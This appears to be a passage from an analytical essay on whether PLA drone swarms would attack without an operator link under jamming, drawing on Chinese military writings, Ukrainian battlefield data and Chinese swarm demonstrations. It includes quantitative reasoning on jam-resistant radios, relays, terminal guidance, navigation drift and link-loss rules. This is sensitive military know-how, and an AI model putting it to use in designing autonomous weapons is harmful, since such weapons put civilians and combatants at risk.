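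The text that comes closest to describing a strike without an operator is by Zhao Xiangang and Su Yanqin and appeared in *People's Navy*, the PLA Navy's official newspaper. The China Maritime Studies Institute (CMSI) at the US Naval War College published extracts in English in *Dominating the Battlefield* (Zhao and Su 2024). The text was part of a series that explained intelligent warfare to naval personnel after Xi Jinping's report to the Party congress of October 2022, so the Chinese original dates from between then and the April 2024 translation. Its standing is similar to that of a signed article in PLA Daily.

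Zhao and Su contrast ordinary unmanned systems with intelligent ones. Ordinary systems follow a program or take orders, adapt poorly, and can attack only fixed or fairly slow targets in favourable conditions. Intelligent systems can carry out reconnaissance, identification, decision-making and action in more complex surroundings, "without relying on rear control, based on operational authority given beforehand". The extracts do not define that authority, so it is unclear how much human control would remain.

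The passage is clearly about attacking. It also goes beyond Luo and colleagues, who thought of autonomy as carrying out a program, whereas Zhao and Su treat program control as the limitation to overcome. If a program contains a fixed target, a person chose it before launch, but a machine that identifies targets and decides for itself may attack something that nobody had in mind when it took off.

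The reasons given in these extracts for swarms that need no operator link are less delay, greater flexibility and surprise, not resistance to jamming. According to the extracts, high-value targets appear suddenly and briefly, and an autonomous system avoids the time lost in transmission and in the platform's response to commands from the rear. Transmission is a small part of that delay. A radio signal crosses 50 kilometres in less than a thousandth of a second and takes about a quarter of a second to reach a drone through a high-orbit communications satellite. Most of the delay comes from people looking at pictures, asking permission and deciding, which is also when they might notice a mistake.

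Their examples do little to support the argument. One is the American killing of the Iranian general Qasem Soleimani in January 2020 with an MQ-9 drone, which they call "semi-intelligent". A human crew flies the MQ-9 by remote control, so the case shows the value of endurance, good intelligence and a working link. The other is a palm-sized attack robot called "Killer Bee", which they say was displayed at a United Nations weapons conference in November 2017. Their description closely matches the fictional drone in *Slaughterbots*, a film that campaigners for a ban on such weapons showed at that meeting. They may have mistaken the fictional drone for a real one.

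CMSI's director, Christopher Sharman, writes in its introduction that the article highlights how these systems increase flexibility by "eliminating the need for command and control". This overstates Zhao and Su's claim, since authority given beforehand is a form of command. The same newspaper series included a more cautious article by Zhang Long on what AI can and cannot do in war. Zhang expected AI to transform "the human-centered control and decision-making model", but warned readers not to believe that it could do everything.

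The Chinese texts of 2026 are mostly technical, and they lean towards the weak version. *Software-defined resilient networking architecture for UAV swarms* (Gan, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to pass "control authority" from one drone to another when some are jammed or destroyed. It comes from researchers at a civilian university, though NUDT published it in its journal. The authority is over the communications network, and passing it on does not give any drone permission to fire. *Key Technologies for Loitering Munition Swarm Systems* (Zou, Chang and colleagues, 2026) reviews swarms of munitions that circle until they find a target. It lists weak connectivity and weak computing power among the practical conditions of combat. Weak connectivity makes weak computing power a bigger problem, because a munition that receives less information from outside has to work out more for itself,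 on a processor small and cheap enough to throw away. Weak connectivity still leaves some communication, and much of the review concerns networks that the munitions form among themselves.

The January 2026 television programme about a swarm of more than 200 drones produced the boldest headlines. 3DTested's *China reveals 200 strong drone swarm* reported that an anti-jamming algorithm would let the drones continue operating, in the outlet's words, "even without contact from an operator". Continuing to operate could mean anything from circling to attacking, and the article does not say that the drones would choose and strike a target after losing contact.

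| Text | Part of the lost-link argument it supports | What the swarm does by itself | Version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li (2018) | The enemy contests the spectrum, and contact comes and goes | Coordinates until contact returns | Weak |
| Luo and colleagues (2019) | None directly; the reasons are numbers, cost and surprise | Selects targets and attacks as programmed | Strong, for other reasons |
| Chen Yugong (2020) | The ability to cooperate, which finishing alone requires | Cooperates | Compatible with either |
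| Zhang and Wang (2021) | A centralized swarm fails when its link does | Shares information and coordinates | Unclear on striking |
| Gao Kai and Jun Tan (2024) | Interference degrades some areas more than others | Moves tasks to less affected drones | Weak |
| Zhao and Su (2024) | None directly; the reasons are delay, flexibility and surprise | Identifies, decides and attacks under prior authority | Strong, for other reasons |
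| 3DTested (2026) | Drones may face jamming and lose their operator | Continues operating | Unclear on striking |

None of these writers argues all the way from jamming to a strike without an operator. Some start from jamming but stop short of such a strike, and others describe one but start from a different premise. The strong version of the lost-link argument therefore combines several texts. A PLA officer could easily combine them, and some may have done so in documents that are not public. It would still be wrong to attribute the whole argument to Li, or to quote Zhao and Su as evidence that the PLA wants autonomous strikes *because* of jamming.

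### Arguments from speed, numbers and workload

The lost-link argument often appears alongside other arguments for autonomous swarms. It differs from them because it depends on the enemy being able to jam the radio link. The others would hold almost as well if the link could not be jammed.

The argument from speed would still apply if the link never failed, because people would still need time to decide. Zhao and Su rely on this argument, and so do Pei and Shi (2026), of the PLA's National Defence University, in a *Science and Technology Daily* article on the year's trends in unmanned warfare. Pei and Shi report expert predictions that the tempo of battle will multiply and that "discovery means destruction" will become normal. If that is right, a commander has a reason to remove the human from the decision even when the link works perfectly.

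Luo and colleagues argue that a swarm of cheap drones that divides up its own targets would have a similar effect to a "saturation attack" at a much lower price. In a saturation attack, an idea they credit to a Soviet naval commander of the 1980s, many missiles approach an aircraft-carrier group from different directions within a short time and overwhelm its defences. Most countries could not afford the launchers and missiles or manage the coordination. The argument supports coordination among the drones, but an operator could still start the attack, watch it and call it off.

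Workload is a more direct reason for autonomy. Chinese state television said one soldier had flown 200 drones, which is possible only if the drones do most of the flying. The soldier also could not check every attack quickly, since 200 approvals at ten seconds each would take more than half an hour. The soldier could instead approve one plan for the whole swarm. A human would still make a decision, but it would cover far more. Pei and Shi mention a Swedish exercise in which a single soldier controlled a hundred self-organizing drones, so the problem is not specific to China or to jamming.

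Several of the advantages that Ditter found in Chinese writing do not concern autonomy and can apply even to a drone that a person flies by remote control throughout. Drones risk fewer soldiers' lives, small and medium ones are cheap, their operators are easier to train, and they help a weaker force against a stronger one.

Different reasons for letting a swarm act alone lead to different rules. Suppose the jammer near the radar station breaks down while the forty drones are still ten minutes away, and the operator's screen comes back on. If lost contact was the only reason, the operator should regain the power to call off the attack, but if the reason was speed, the swarm would carry on without waiting for the operator's answer.

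## Can the operator stay connected under jamming?

Russia and Ukraine jam each other's drones along the whole front, and both have spent years finding ways to keep operators connected to their drones. Their war is the best available test of a common assumption in PLA writing that an enemy will cut this link at the decisive moment.

### What the figures from Ukraine measure

The highest recent figure comes from the 7th Air Assault Corps, which does the jamming itself. In *95% of enemy drones neutralized by EW systems* (2025), it claimed to suppress up to 95 per cent of enemy drones by electronic warfare. This is a maximum, not an average, and the corps made the claim while celebrating its own work on 12 September 2025, the day Ukraine honours its electronic-warfare specialists.

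By August 2026, Ukraine's 413th "Raid" Regiment had published a count of the Russian drones it had suppressed. According to Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian unit downs 696 Russian drones in 19 days without firing shot*, its operators suppressed 50 Molniya drones and 646 FPV (first-person-view) drones, which a pilot flies by watching the picture from the drone's camera. That is about 37 drones a day, but calculating the share of drones stopped would also require the number that got through.

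Estimates for Ukrainian drones flying the other way include losses to guns, missiles and netting as well as jamming, so they don't measure how often links are lost. The Reset's *Drone Wars*, an article in the British politician Tom Tugendhat's newsletter, says that only around 30 per cent get past Russian defences and gives jamming as the main reason. Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses* reports the lower figure from a study by the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British think tank.

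Two of the best-known figures concern weapons that need no operator link. Ukrinform's *Share of Russian drones “lost” due to EW increased to 45%* reports a finding by the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), a US think tank, apparently from late 2024, about Russia's Shahed-type attack drones. A basic Shahed flies to coordinates entered before launch, so electronic warfare mostly targets its satellite navigation. The second weapon is GMLRS, an American guided rocket that steers by satellite and inertial navigation. Ukraine's armed forces told researchers that the rocket's share of successful hits fell from nearly 70 per cent in 2022 to around 30 per cent in 2023–24, and often to about 8 per cent in 2025. Militarnyi attributes a significant part of the decline to electronic warfare, alongside better Russian interception.

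Both weapons were already autonomous in the narrow sense that they did not need a link to an operator, yet interference still ruined many of their attacks. The evidence from Ukraine is therefore stronger for the claim that the enemy will contest the spectrum than for the claim that autonomy is the remedy.

### Why the rate changes with place and month

A jammer works only on the frequencies it covers. In 2023 drones used a few standard frequencies, then moved to others as jammers began to cover those, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *A shield against FPV drones* (2025). Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian specialist in military radio, told the outlet that in one sector 20 per cent of Russian drones flew on 400 to 490 megahertz and another 30 per cent on 720 to 1,020 megahertz. A unit there whose jammer covered only the higher band could stop at most 30 per cent of the drones. With the right equipment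 it might stop nearly all of them, until the Russians changed frequency again.

The supply of jammers also varies. RUSI found dedicated anti-drone electronic warfare at every level of Russia's ground forces, according to the trade publication Unmanned Airspace. But jammers are transmitters, so an enemy can locate and attack them. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Ukraine's Drone Innovation Reversed Russia's Momentum* describes Ukrainian strikes on electronic-warfare and radar sites in spring 2026 that reduced Russia's capacity to stop later attacks. After such a strike, a unit can lose far fewer drones to jamming even if its radios haven't changed.

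Weather also makes it harder to count the drones lost to jamming, because from the ground, a drone whose battery failed may look much like one that lost its signal. Pilots of Ukrainian interceptor drones told the Kyiv Independent, in *Winter has grounded Ukraine's interceptor drones, gutting Kyiv's air defense* (2026), that their batteries performed poorly in temperatures as low as −20°C, and fog and low cloud made flying even harder.

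No rate from Ukraine applies directly to the Taiwan Strait. Short-range jammers have built up along the fronts in Ukraine over years, but at sea there are few places to put them except on ships. China would also attack Taiwan's transmitters from the first hours. However, American forces could bring airborne jammers, which have a much longer line of sight than jammers in a trench.

### What Chinese writers took from the war

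Ditter's survey includes a 2023 article from *Defense Science and Technology Industry*, the journal of the state agency that oversees China's arms industry. Its author lists four weaknesses that the war exposed:

- Drones on both sides lack jamming equipment and passive protection of their own, which leaves the larger ones open to attack.
- New drones are hard to fit into existing combat systems, especially small and medium ones that use electronic warfare.
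- Russia's drones lag behind those of other countries, fly too low and carry too little.
- Russian air defences were not ready for Ukraine's growing drone attacks.

The list does not include a lost operator link. The author's advice is more relevant, since it includes research on swarms and electronic countermeasures, a study of "insufficient communication", and new ways for crewed and uncrewed aircraft to train together. As Ditter summarizes it, this advice amounts to better links and closer teamwork with people, and does not call for drones that attack without operator contact.

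The other account, also from 2023, is in *Small Arms*, another NORINCO magazine. It calls the "electromagnetic gun" the most successful anti-drone weapon of the war. It says that one such gun, Russia's REX-1, interferes with mobile-phone signals and suppresses four satellite navigation systems: GPS, Russia's GLONASS, Europe's Galileo and China's own BeiDou. A PLA swarm that relied on BeiDou would therefore be vulnerable even if it needed no operator.

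Both articles predate the mass use of fibre-optic drones, and Ditter's survey stops in 2024. Statements from the last two years point in different directions. The Institute for the Study of War's *Lessons learned with Chinese Characteristics* (2026) finds that the PLA has discussed since at least 2020 how AI could let a single command node coordinate dozens of drones at once, which would depend on links. Hosford's *China's Civil-Military Drone Fusion* (2026) notes that CETC engineers claimed on television in 2026 that their drones could complete a mission together "even with zero signal". Neither is evidence of how PLA officers now read the jamming in Ukraine, because the first describes an ambition and the second advertises a product.

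### Radios that are harder to jam

The simplest way to keep contact is to make the jammer spread its power thinly. In frequency hopping, the sender and receiver switch channels many times a second in an order they both know. In direct-sequence spread spectrum, the sender spreads each bit across a wide band, and the receiver uses a shared code to recover it. The jamming does not match the code, so it stays spread out.

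The gain is roughly the width of the band divided by the data rate. In the earlier example of forty drones, the jamming was 1,000 times stronger than the operator's signal when it reached a drone. If the ship sends 1,000 bits of commands a second across 100 megahertz, the gain is 100,000, and the commands end up 100 times stronger than the jamming.

Video needs far more data, perhaps 2 million bits a second, so spreading it over the same band gives a gain of only 50. Suppose a drone sends video to the ship with 1 watt from 50 kilometres away, and the 100-watt jammer is 5 kilometres beyond the drone and in view of the ship. The jamming reaches the ship about 83 times stronger than the video, which is more than a gain of 50 can overcome, so the picture is lost. Forty drones sending video at once would also need 80 million bits a second, which leaves almost no room for spreading.

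Reports from the front fit this pattern. Schwennesen, in *Eyewitness to war*, writes that Russian interference has not broken the control links of Ukraine's small drones, many of which use cheap commercial parts to hop between frequencies. He calls video the acute weakness on both sides. Yaroslav Filimonov, head of the Ukrainian electronic-warfare company Kvertus, writes in Novyny.LIVE's *Hunting drones* that the effective range of plain white-noise jammers is "shrinking dramatically". His company sells more sophisticated systems, so he has an interest in saying this, but Schwennesen's account makes it more believable.

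A directional antenna also helps, because it is more sensitive towards the operator than towards the jammer. If it picks up the operator's signal a hundred times better than the jammer's, it reduces a thousandfold disadvantage to tenfold. The antenna adds weight and cost, and it has to stay pointed at the operator as the drone turns. It works well on drones that fly towards a jammer with the ship behind them. It helps the ship much less, because the drones and the jammer are in the same direction from there. A ring of jammers around the target would also make it less effective on the drones.

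### Relays and cables

A relay drone shortens the last leg of the signal's path. With the ordinary radios in the example, and the ship and every relay transmitting at 10 watts, the operator would need a line of eight relays to stay in contact until the drones were 5 kilometres from the jammer. If each relay had a 90 per cent chance of surviving, the whole line would survive only 43 per cent of the time. Relays become practical with better radios. The figures below assume that spreading and antennas together weaken the jamming a hundredfold, and that the drones fly at 100 kilometres an hour towards a jammer 55 kilometres from the ship.

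| Equipment | Contact ends at this distance from the jammer | Remaining flight time |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary radio | 42 km | 25 minutes |
| Jam-resistant radio | 13 km | 8 minutes |
| Jam-resistant radio and one relay, 20 km from the jammer | 4.8 km | 3 minutes |

These measures shorten the gap but do not eliminate it, because the drones keep approaching the jammer while the relay stays back. How much the gap matters depends on what the target can do in three minutes.

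Russia has built relays into the Shahed. In the second half of 2025, Filimonov writes, Ukrainians found cameras, antennas and mesh modems in the wreckage of Shaheds they had shot down. The drones fly in a chain and pass data along it to the operator and back, which has let Russia hit moving targets such as trains. This is evidence against the lost-link argument. Russia added an operator to a drone that didn't need one, because a person with a working link could find targets that a drone flying to fixed coordinates would miss.

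Satellite links reach farther, but whoever runs the satellites can cut them off. On 1 February 2026 SpaceX blocked Russian users in Ukraine from Starlink, its satellite internet service. The Institute for the Study of War judged in *Russia's Quest to Intensify the Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign* that this was already degrading Russia's ability to hit supply lines at long range, while Russian forces turned to mesh networks and "mothership" drones. China could avoid that risk by using its own satellites, though an enemy might still jam or attack them. Chinese firms are also working on longer direct links, and Hosford points to a 100-kilometre data link on the Chinese market, a range few civilian buyers need.

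A drone controlled through a fibre-optic cable needs no radio link. The fibre, thinner than a fishing line, unwinds behind the drone, carrying commands to it and a clear picture back to the pilot. Because the pilot can see the ground, the drone can also fly without satellite navigation. Russia first used such drones on a large scale in its Kursk region in August 2024, against the Ukrainian troops' only supply route there. Atlantic Council's *Fiber-optic drones have emerged as critical kit for both Russia and Ukraine* links the drones to a reversal in losses, with Ukraine losing 25 per cent more vehicles than Russia in that sector. Ukraine has since approved more than 80 designs of its own, and one unit flies a model with a range of about 40 kilometres.

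The price of fibre-optic cable has risen steeply. UA.News' *Russia Has Gained an Edge Over Ukraine in Fiber-Optic Cable Procurement*, citing the Financial Times, reports a rise from about $4 to nearly $30 a kilometre. The Kyiv Independent puts a 50-kilometre spool at about $2,500, up from $300, while a complete radio-controlled FPV drone can cost as little as $350. At that price, spools for forty drones would cost $100,000. The expense might matter less to the PLA, since China makes more than half of the world's optical fibre and PLA authors expect to pay up to $10,000 for a single swarm drone.

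The physical layout of the cables is the more serious obstacle for a swarm. Filimonov lists spool weight, snagging and poor manoeuvrability in towns among the drawbacks of a single cable, and a swarm of forty drones would trail forty cables while the drones kept changing places. One cabled drone could pass orders to its neighbours by short-range radio, but then the whole group would depend on one cable. The Taiwan Strait is about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest, so the cables would have to start from ships or aircraft well within reach of coastal defences.

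### A crew close to the swarm

The operator can also move closer, in a crewed aircraft that flies behind or beside the drones, which makes the link much shorter than one from a ship. PLA writers call this arrangement's form of control "command by intervention". The drones carry out the task and the crew steps in only when needed, which in Li Jiafu's terms puts the crew on the loop.

China Aerospace Studies Institute's *9th Aviation Brigade Likely Validates Manned-Unmanned Teaming Combat Methods* reports that PLA Air Force combat units began helping to test manned-unmanned teaming as early as 2024. A maintainer with the 9th Aviation Brigade, based at Wuhu, claims that his unit helped validate "coordinated penetration operations" by J-20 stealth fighters and drones. One maintainer's claim is weak evidence of how well the method works, but it suggests that the PLA is investing in nearby human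 control as well as in swarms that can operate without it.

Controlling the drones from a crewed aircraft puts the crew in danger. With the jam-resistant radio from the example and the same 10-watt transmitter, the aircraft would have to stay within about 16 kilometres of the drones when they were 5 kilometres from the jammer, probably inside the range of the target's air defences. A stronger transmitter would let it stay farther away, but doubling the distance takes four times the power, and the stronger signal would make a stealth aircraft easier to detect.

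PLA writers also worry that the data links between the aircraft, and the satellites that support them, may fail. This is awkward for command by intervention, because the crew is silent most of the time. A drone that needs approval for each strike holds its fire when it receives no signal, but under command by intervention it carries on, even if jamming has blocked an order to stop. Engineers can partly fix this with a "heartbeat", a short signal that the crew's aircraft sends every few seconds to confirm the link. If the heartbeat stops, the drone can apply its link-loss rule.

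### When the machine flies only the last stretch

Terminal guidance is designed to let the operator choose a target before the link is lost. The operator marks the target on the video, and software finds the same object in each new frame and steers the drone to keep it in the centre. If the link then fails, the drone completes the attack on the chosen target.

When the target carries the jammer, the jamming is strongest in the last few hundred metres, so machine guidance has to cover only that stretch. RUSI reports that Russian vehicles and positions now often have short-range jammers. Russia has also begun to fit some Shaheds with rear-mounted jammers to cut the links of the interceptors that chase them. Euromaidan Press' *Russia is bolting jammers onto its Shahed drones* quotes a US analyst who finds the early results mixed.

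The Reset says that half of the drones Ukraine procured in 2025 were meant to have some form of AI guidance, up from less than 1 per cent before, with thermal sensors taking control in the final approach. The figure describes planned purchases, and "some form" covers a wide range of systems. Filimonov adds that no mass-produced drone able to find and strike targets without an operator appeared in 2025, although tests were under way. On his account, the two armies had not yet moved from drones that complete an attack to drones that choose the target, despite some of the heaviest jamming in the world. In China, the small company Xuzhou Shuotai Technology advertises a vision module with "autonomous target recognition" that fits a 10-inch quadrotor. Hosford reads the advertisement as a bid for military contracts.

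The technique works only if the operator can see the target before contact ends. In an image 1,920 pixels across from a camera with a 90-degree view, a vehicle 6 metres long spans about fifteen pixels at 500 metres, perhaps enough to recognize and track. At 4.8 kilometres, where the best radio in the table loses contact, it spans one or two. A zoom lens would help, but it has drawbacks. Without one, the operator could not see the vehicle well enough to mark it, and the software would have to pick it out by itself.

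Terminal guidance is also harder to use with many drones. At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone covers the last 500 metres in 18 seconds, which gives a pilot enough time to mark one target but not forty. It therefore suits a swarm best when all the drones attack the same target, such as the radar station.

The software can also switch from tracking a target to selecting one in mid-flight. If the marked vehicle drives behind a barn, the software may give up or search for a similar shape. In the second case, the operator has not chosen what the drone hits.

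### Which missions leave autonomy as the only remedy

For many of the jobs that Chinese authors give to swarms, autonomy cannot replace the link because the swarm's purpose is to supply information to others. In a 2020 article that Ditter summarizes, NUDT researchers assign swarms to every phase of an island landing. The swarms would watch enemy positions, send tactical intelligence back to the command post and provide targets for long-range weapons. Authors from the Dalian Naval Academy would use drones to warn ships of incoming Taiwanese anti-ship missiles, which also requires a working link.

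| Mission | What can keep or replace contact | Does a lost link force the machine to choose targets? |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning and spotting for artillery | Relays and hardened links | No; without a link the mission fails |
| Photographing a coast for later use | Storing the images and bringing them home | No |
| Strike within about 40 km | Cable, or a target that the operator marks before contact ends | No |
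| Strike on a fixed site under heavy jamming | Coordinates set before launch and navigation that works without satellites | No, though the swarm must fly on alone |
| Hunt for mobile launchers under heavy jamming | A relay or crewed aircraft, if one can get close enough | Yes, if neither can and the attack cannot wait |

The radar station belongs in the fourth row. It does not move, so a person can choose it days ahead, and the forty drones only need to find their way to it.

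Mobile launchers are especially hard to attack under jamming, and the PLA has studied this case. In June 2024 a team under Chen Huijie, a PLA engineer, published simulations of a blockade of an island shaped roughly like Taiwan, using only uncrewed platforms. The mobile threats in the simulations were "widely dispersed, highly concealed, and time-sensitive", so nobody could pinpoint their positions before launch. If continuous jamming cut the swarm off from every operator and relay until after the launchers had fired, only a swarm that chose its own targets could attack them in time.

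Even that mission might keep a link. Chen's force included reconnaissance drones that fly higher than 20 kilometres, where Ditter reports that most air-defence missiles can't reach them. A relay at that height would have a radio horizon more than 500 kilometres away. Its signal would also reach the strike drones from above while most jamming came from below, and directional antennas work best in that arrangement.

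## What can a swarm do after losing its operator?

A relay flying at 20 kilometres might keep the operator in touch with the forty drones, but it might also fail or never arrive. Without it, the drones have to take over the work of the operator and the ground station. They must determine their positions, find the target, share their detections, reassign tasks after losses, and detect that contact has ended. All of this becomes harder if jamming also breaks the links between the drones.

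### What has to move on board

Losing satellite navigation alone can end a drone's flight. *China's advanced domestic anti-UAV systems take spotlight* (Liang and Liu, 2026) describes a jammer on display in Beijing that stops a drone from obtaining its position and so disrupts its flight control. A drone can keep estimating its position with inertial sensors, which measure acceleration and rotation. Its computer adds up the accelerations to get speed and the speeds to get distance, so a small constant error in measured acceleration produces a growing position error. This position error is about ½bt², where b is the acceleration error and t is the time since the last good position.

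Suppose a cheap sensor has an error of 0.01 metres per second squared, about a thousandth of gravity, and satellite navigation fails at the same moment as the operator link. In the earlier example, a drone with a jam-resistant radio and a relay had 3 minutes left to fly after losing contact, and its estimated position would drift by about 160 metres in that time. Without the relay, the drone had 8 minutes left and the estimate would drift by more than a kilometre, too much to find a radar station by coordinates alone.

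A camera can correct the drift by matching the ground below with stored images, but the open sea has no fixed features to match. Drones launched from a ship could not use this method until they reached the coast. Drones can also measure the distances between them by radio and combine their position estimates. If forty drones have independent errors, averaging reduces the error by a factor of about six, the square root of forty. Averaging does not reduce an error that all the drones share, such as a fault common to one batch of sensors. Without inter-drone links, each drone has only its own drifting estimate, and the formation gradually disperses unless the drones can follow one another by camera.

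Near the target, the drones depend on their own cameras, infrared imagers or radio receivers. A receiver that picks up the radar's emissions measures direction but not distance, so two drones have to cross their bearings to locate the source. From 10 kilometres away, the bearings of two drones 200 metres apart differ by only about 1 degree, which is useless if the receivers have an error of 1 degree. Drones 2 kilometres apart get an ample difference of about 11 degrees, but in the earlier example drones that far apart lost contact with each other 20 kilometres from the jammer, so they couldn't combine their bearings. A single drone can locate the radar by taking bearings from several points along a curved path, provided that the radar's crew doesn't switch it off first.

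When the links between drones are weak, they can't share most of what they detect. Suppose each of the forty drones broadcasts its position, heading and latest sighting in a 200-bit message. One round takes 8,000 bits, but only 5,000 fit into the half-second gap in the jamming described earlier, so the software has to rank the messages, perhaps putting a new sighting ahead of a routine position report. Between gaps, each drone works from stored data. A five-minute-old position is good enough for a radar station, but in five minutes a lorry travelling at 50 kilometres an hour could be anywhere in a circle of about 55 square kilometres.

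If the links between drones stay down, a drone can only infer what the others have found. The Chinese paper *Active Communication Masked Reconstruction for Partial Observability in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* warns that a reconstruction of the whole situation from one agent's observations is inaccurate and may interfere with its decisions. (An agent is any unit that makes its own decisions, such as a drone.) To address this, the researchers had each agent in the video game StarCraft communicate with the few others most relevant to it, which saves bandwidth but still requires a link.

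Reassigning work after losses usually takes even more messages. *Autonomous Teaming and Task Collaboration for Multi-Agent Systems in Dynamic Environments* sets out a method for combat units whose command structure has broken down. The units sort themselves into groups, the groups bid for tasks, and the members of each group bid for their shares. Units then exchange tasks where this improves the overall plan.

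Suppose that ten drones have to attack ten targets without communicating. If each drone picks a target at random, each target has a 35 per cent chance (0.9¹⁰) of being missed. On average, three or four targets are missed while several drones attack the same target elsewhere. The commander can avoid this by assigning one target to each drone before launch, but then no other drone takes over if one is shot down. If a swarm splits into two groups, each group may treat the other as destroyed and take on all its tasks.

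Detecting the loss of contact is also complicated. Silence can result from jamming, a hill in the way, a broken radio or an operator with nothing to send. A regular heartbeat signal rules out the last of these, but the designer still has to decide how long the drone should wait. If the operator sends one heartbeat a second and a tenth of them fail to arrive, at random, a drone that declares the link lost after three misses in a row will be wrong about once every 18 minutes. Among forty drones, there will be a false alarm about every half minute. Waiting for ten misses in a row makes false alarms extremely rare but takes 10 seconds, during which the drone flies about 280 metres. Real jamming tends to remove messages in bursts, which makes the right waiting time harder to calculate than in this example.

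Links between the drones also help here, because one drone that still receives the operator's signal can pass it to the others. Without these links, some of the forty drones may already be applying their link-loss rule while others nearby are still under supervision.

### Central and local coordination

As the jamming example showed, long links to a command centre fail before short links between neighbouring drones, but information spreads more slowly when drones coordinate only with their neighbours. If forty drones fly in a line and each exchanges messages only with those next to it, a sighting at one end takes 39 exchanges to reach the other. At one exchange a second, the drones fly more than a kilometre in that time. Through a command centre, the same sighting takes only two steps, from the drone to the centre and from the centre to the other drones.

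Some Chinese engineers accept the central layout and try to make it work better under attack. In *基于时空频谱感知的无人机群电磁对抗智能决策*, a Harbin Engineering University paper on electromagnetic contests between drone swarms, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) treat a star-shaped network as a fixed constraint. Their simulated drones communicate, scout and jam against an opponent that also makes intelligent decisions. Each drone sees only part of the situation, so it uses a memory of past events to infer the rest and predict the opponent's actions. In simulation, the method clearly outperformed its baselines in electromagnetic advantage and in avoiding frequency conflicts.

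Local coordination is harder to predict because no single computer holds the plan. Forty drones have 780 possible pairs, and any pair may be in or out of contact at a given moment. The number of possible networks has 235 digits, so testers can try only a tiny fraction of them. Two flights with the same orders can end differently because one message arrived a second late. Anyone who approves a swarm before launch is therefore approving a range of behaviour, without knowing exactly what the swarm will do.

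Researchers working on these methods describe the same difficulty. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) write in *Decentralized task coordination and active sensing for multi-agent systems* that short-range or intermittent links make it significantly harder for agents to coordinate effectively, especially in surroundings they only partly know. Yang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *A Spatiotemporal Graph Reasoning Approach for Pursuit-Evasion Game With Communication Limits*, study drones that try to encircle a faster target among tall buildings. When the buildings block signals, the drones' observations fluctuate and their strategy becomes less efficient. Encirclement is demanding because a single drone in the wrong place leaves the target a way out.

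### What Chinese swarms have shown in flight

A state documentary for the PLA's 96th anniversary, in August 2023, showed NUDT testing a drone swarm that could "self-repair". Global Times' *PLA unveils 'self-repairing' drone swarm, interactive AR tech* (2023) reports that the test used dozens of mid-sized fixed-wing drones of different types, including one that takes off and lands vertically. One by one, the drones lost communication and navigation with their ground station. They restored the links using other drones' anti-jamming algorithms. The swarm then planned its path, searched a wide area and guided loitering munitions to destroy the target.

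The drones regained their links before the search and the strike. As described, the test is therefore evidence that a swarm can repair its network through neighbouring drones, but not that it can attack without an operator. The sequence also made recovery fairly easy. In a close formation approaching a jammer, all the drones would lose contact with the operator at nearly the same time, and none would have a working link to share.

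State media reported the swarm's performance as described by NUDT, its developer. Global Times gives no date for the test and cites no independent check. According to the documentary, the drones had trained through millions of offline simulations and hundreds of real flights. Those flights make the claim more credible than simulation alone would, but they give little indication of how strong the interference was.

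In the bigger NUDT test that state television showed in January 2026, the 200 or more drones under one soldier took off at once from several vehicles. The footage showed researchers following the live status of many drones on a single screen, so the drones' reports were reaching the ground at that point. According to the programme, NUDT had tested the anti-jamming algorithm under electromagnetic interference. Xiang Xiaojia, who had also appeared in the 2023 documentary, claimed that under interference the drones could plan their own paths and carry out "swarm coverage searches".

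That covers flight and search, but Xiang did not claim the swarm would attack after losing its operator. The published accounts again come from the developer and state television. DroneXL thought the test almost certainly took place in a controlled setting with pre-mapped coordinates, clear skies and few obstacles. This is an informed guess based on reports of the broadcast, and DroneXL did not examine the system.

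CETC's engineers made the broadest claim on television in 2026, when they said their drones can complete a mission together with "zero signal". They were describing a swarm of 96 drones under one person, and said the drones could also "operate entirely on their own without human controls" (Hosford's translation). "Zero signal" could mean no operator link or no radio at all. If the drones cooperate by exchanging messages, they still have a signal of some kind. If they exchange nothing, they must follow a plan set before launch or watch each other with cameras. The engineers' statements also leave open whether the mission includes a strike.

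Hosford finds the claim somewhat more credible because civilian Chinese companies have made similar ones about autonomous control and swarms. This is weak support, since those companies also want to sell drones. No independent test backs the claim.

It may concern the same equipment as Atlas, a CETC swarm system that state television showed on 25 March 2026. EurAsian Times (2026) calls the broadcast the first full-process demonstration of Atlas, from reconnaissance to precision strike. The system includes command, launch and support vehicles, and the command vehicle suggests that its designers expect people to direct the swarm when they can. The demonstration is evidence about attack under jamming only if someone was jamming the drones at the time.

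*Drone swarm tech valued by both defense and civilian sectors* (Liang, 2026) summarizes a more cautious article from September 2026 by CETC's Intelligent Technology Research Institute. The institute considers swarms of identical drones mature and says they can recover on their own from combat losses, broken communications and electromagnetic interference. But it says resilience in denied environments "remains an ongoing challenge" for swarms that mix different kinds of machines across air, land and sea. Recognition of small targets against cluttered backgrounds also needs improvement.

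The 96-drone claim is consistent with the article if the 96 drones were identical. Even so, the institute lists jamming resistance among its research priorities, asks for more realistic drills and complains that the industry pays too much attention to hype. These admissions run against CETC's commercial interest, so they deserve more weight than its engineers' boasts on television.

Two earlier American assessments were also cautious. According to The Washington Times (2025), CASI judged in April 2025 that neither swarming nor manned-unmanned teaming was "fully realized" in the PLA, though it thought swarms were the more likely of the two to appear in a near-term conflict. Three months later, Ditter wrote that China had largely lagged behind the leading military powers in research on autonomous and semi-autonomous swarms.

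### The HG-STR simulation and its perfect score

None of the flight demonstrations has clearly shown drones attacking after losing their operator, but Chinese engineers have simulated it. Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026) present Heterogeneous Graph Spatio-Temporal Reasoning (HG-STR) in *Autonomous decision-making method for integrated reconnaissance and strike operations under local observation*. The team is from Northwestern Polytechnical University and Xidian University, and the paper appeared online in May 2026 in *Acta Aeronautica et Astronautica Sinica*, a leading Chinese aeronautics journal.

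The paper addresses a swarm whose communication network keeps breaking into fragments while targets appear, move and disappear. Each drone observes only its own surroundings and can communicate only within a limited radius. It decides what to do in four steps:

1. It builds a graph, a map of relationships, with itself at the centre. The graph contains drones, moving targets and areas to search, and a neural network treats each type differently.
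2. A memory module called a gated recurrent unit carries information forward from earlier moments, so that a brief loss of observation does not make the drone switch back and forth between decisions.
3. An attention mechanism, which learns how much weight to give each piece of information, selects the messages that matter and combines them.
4. A decision network assigns the drone an object to search or attack and determines how much of its resources to use.

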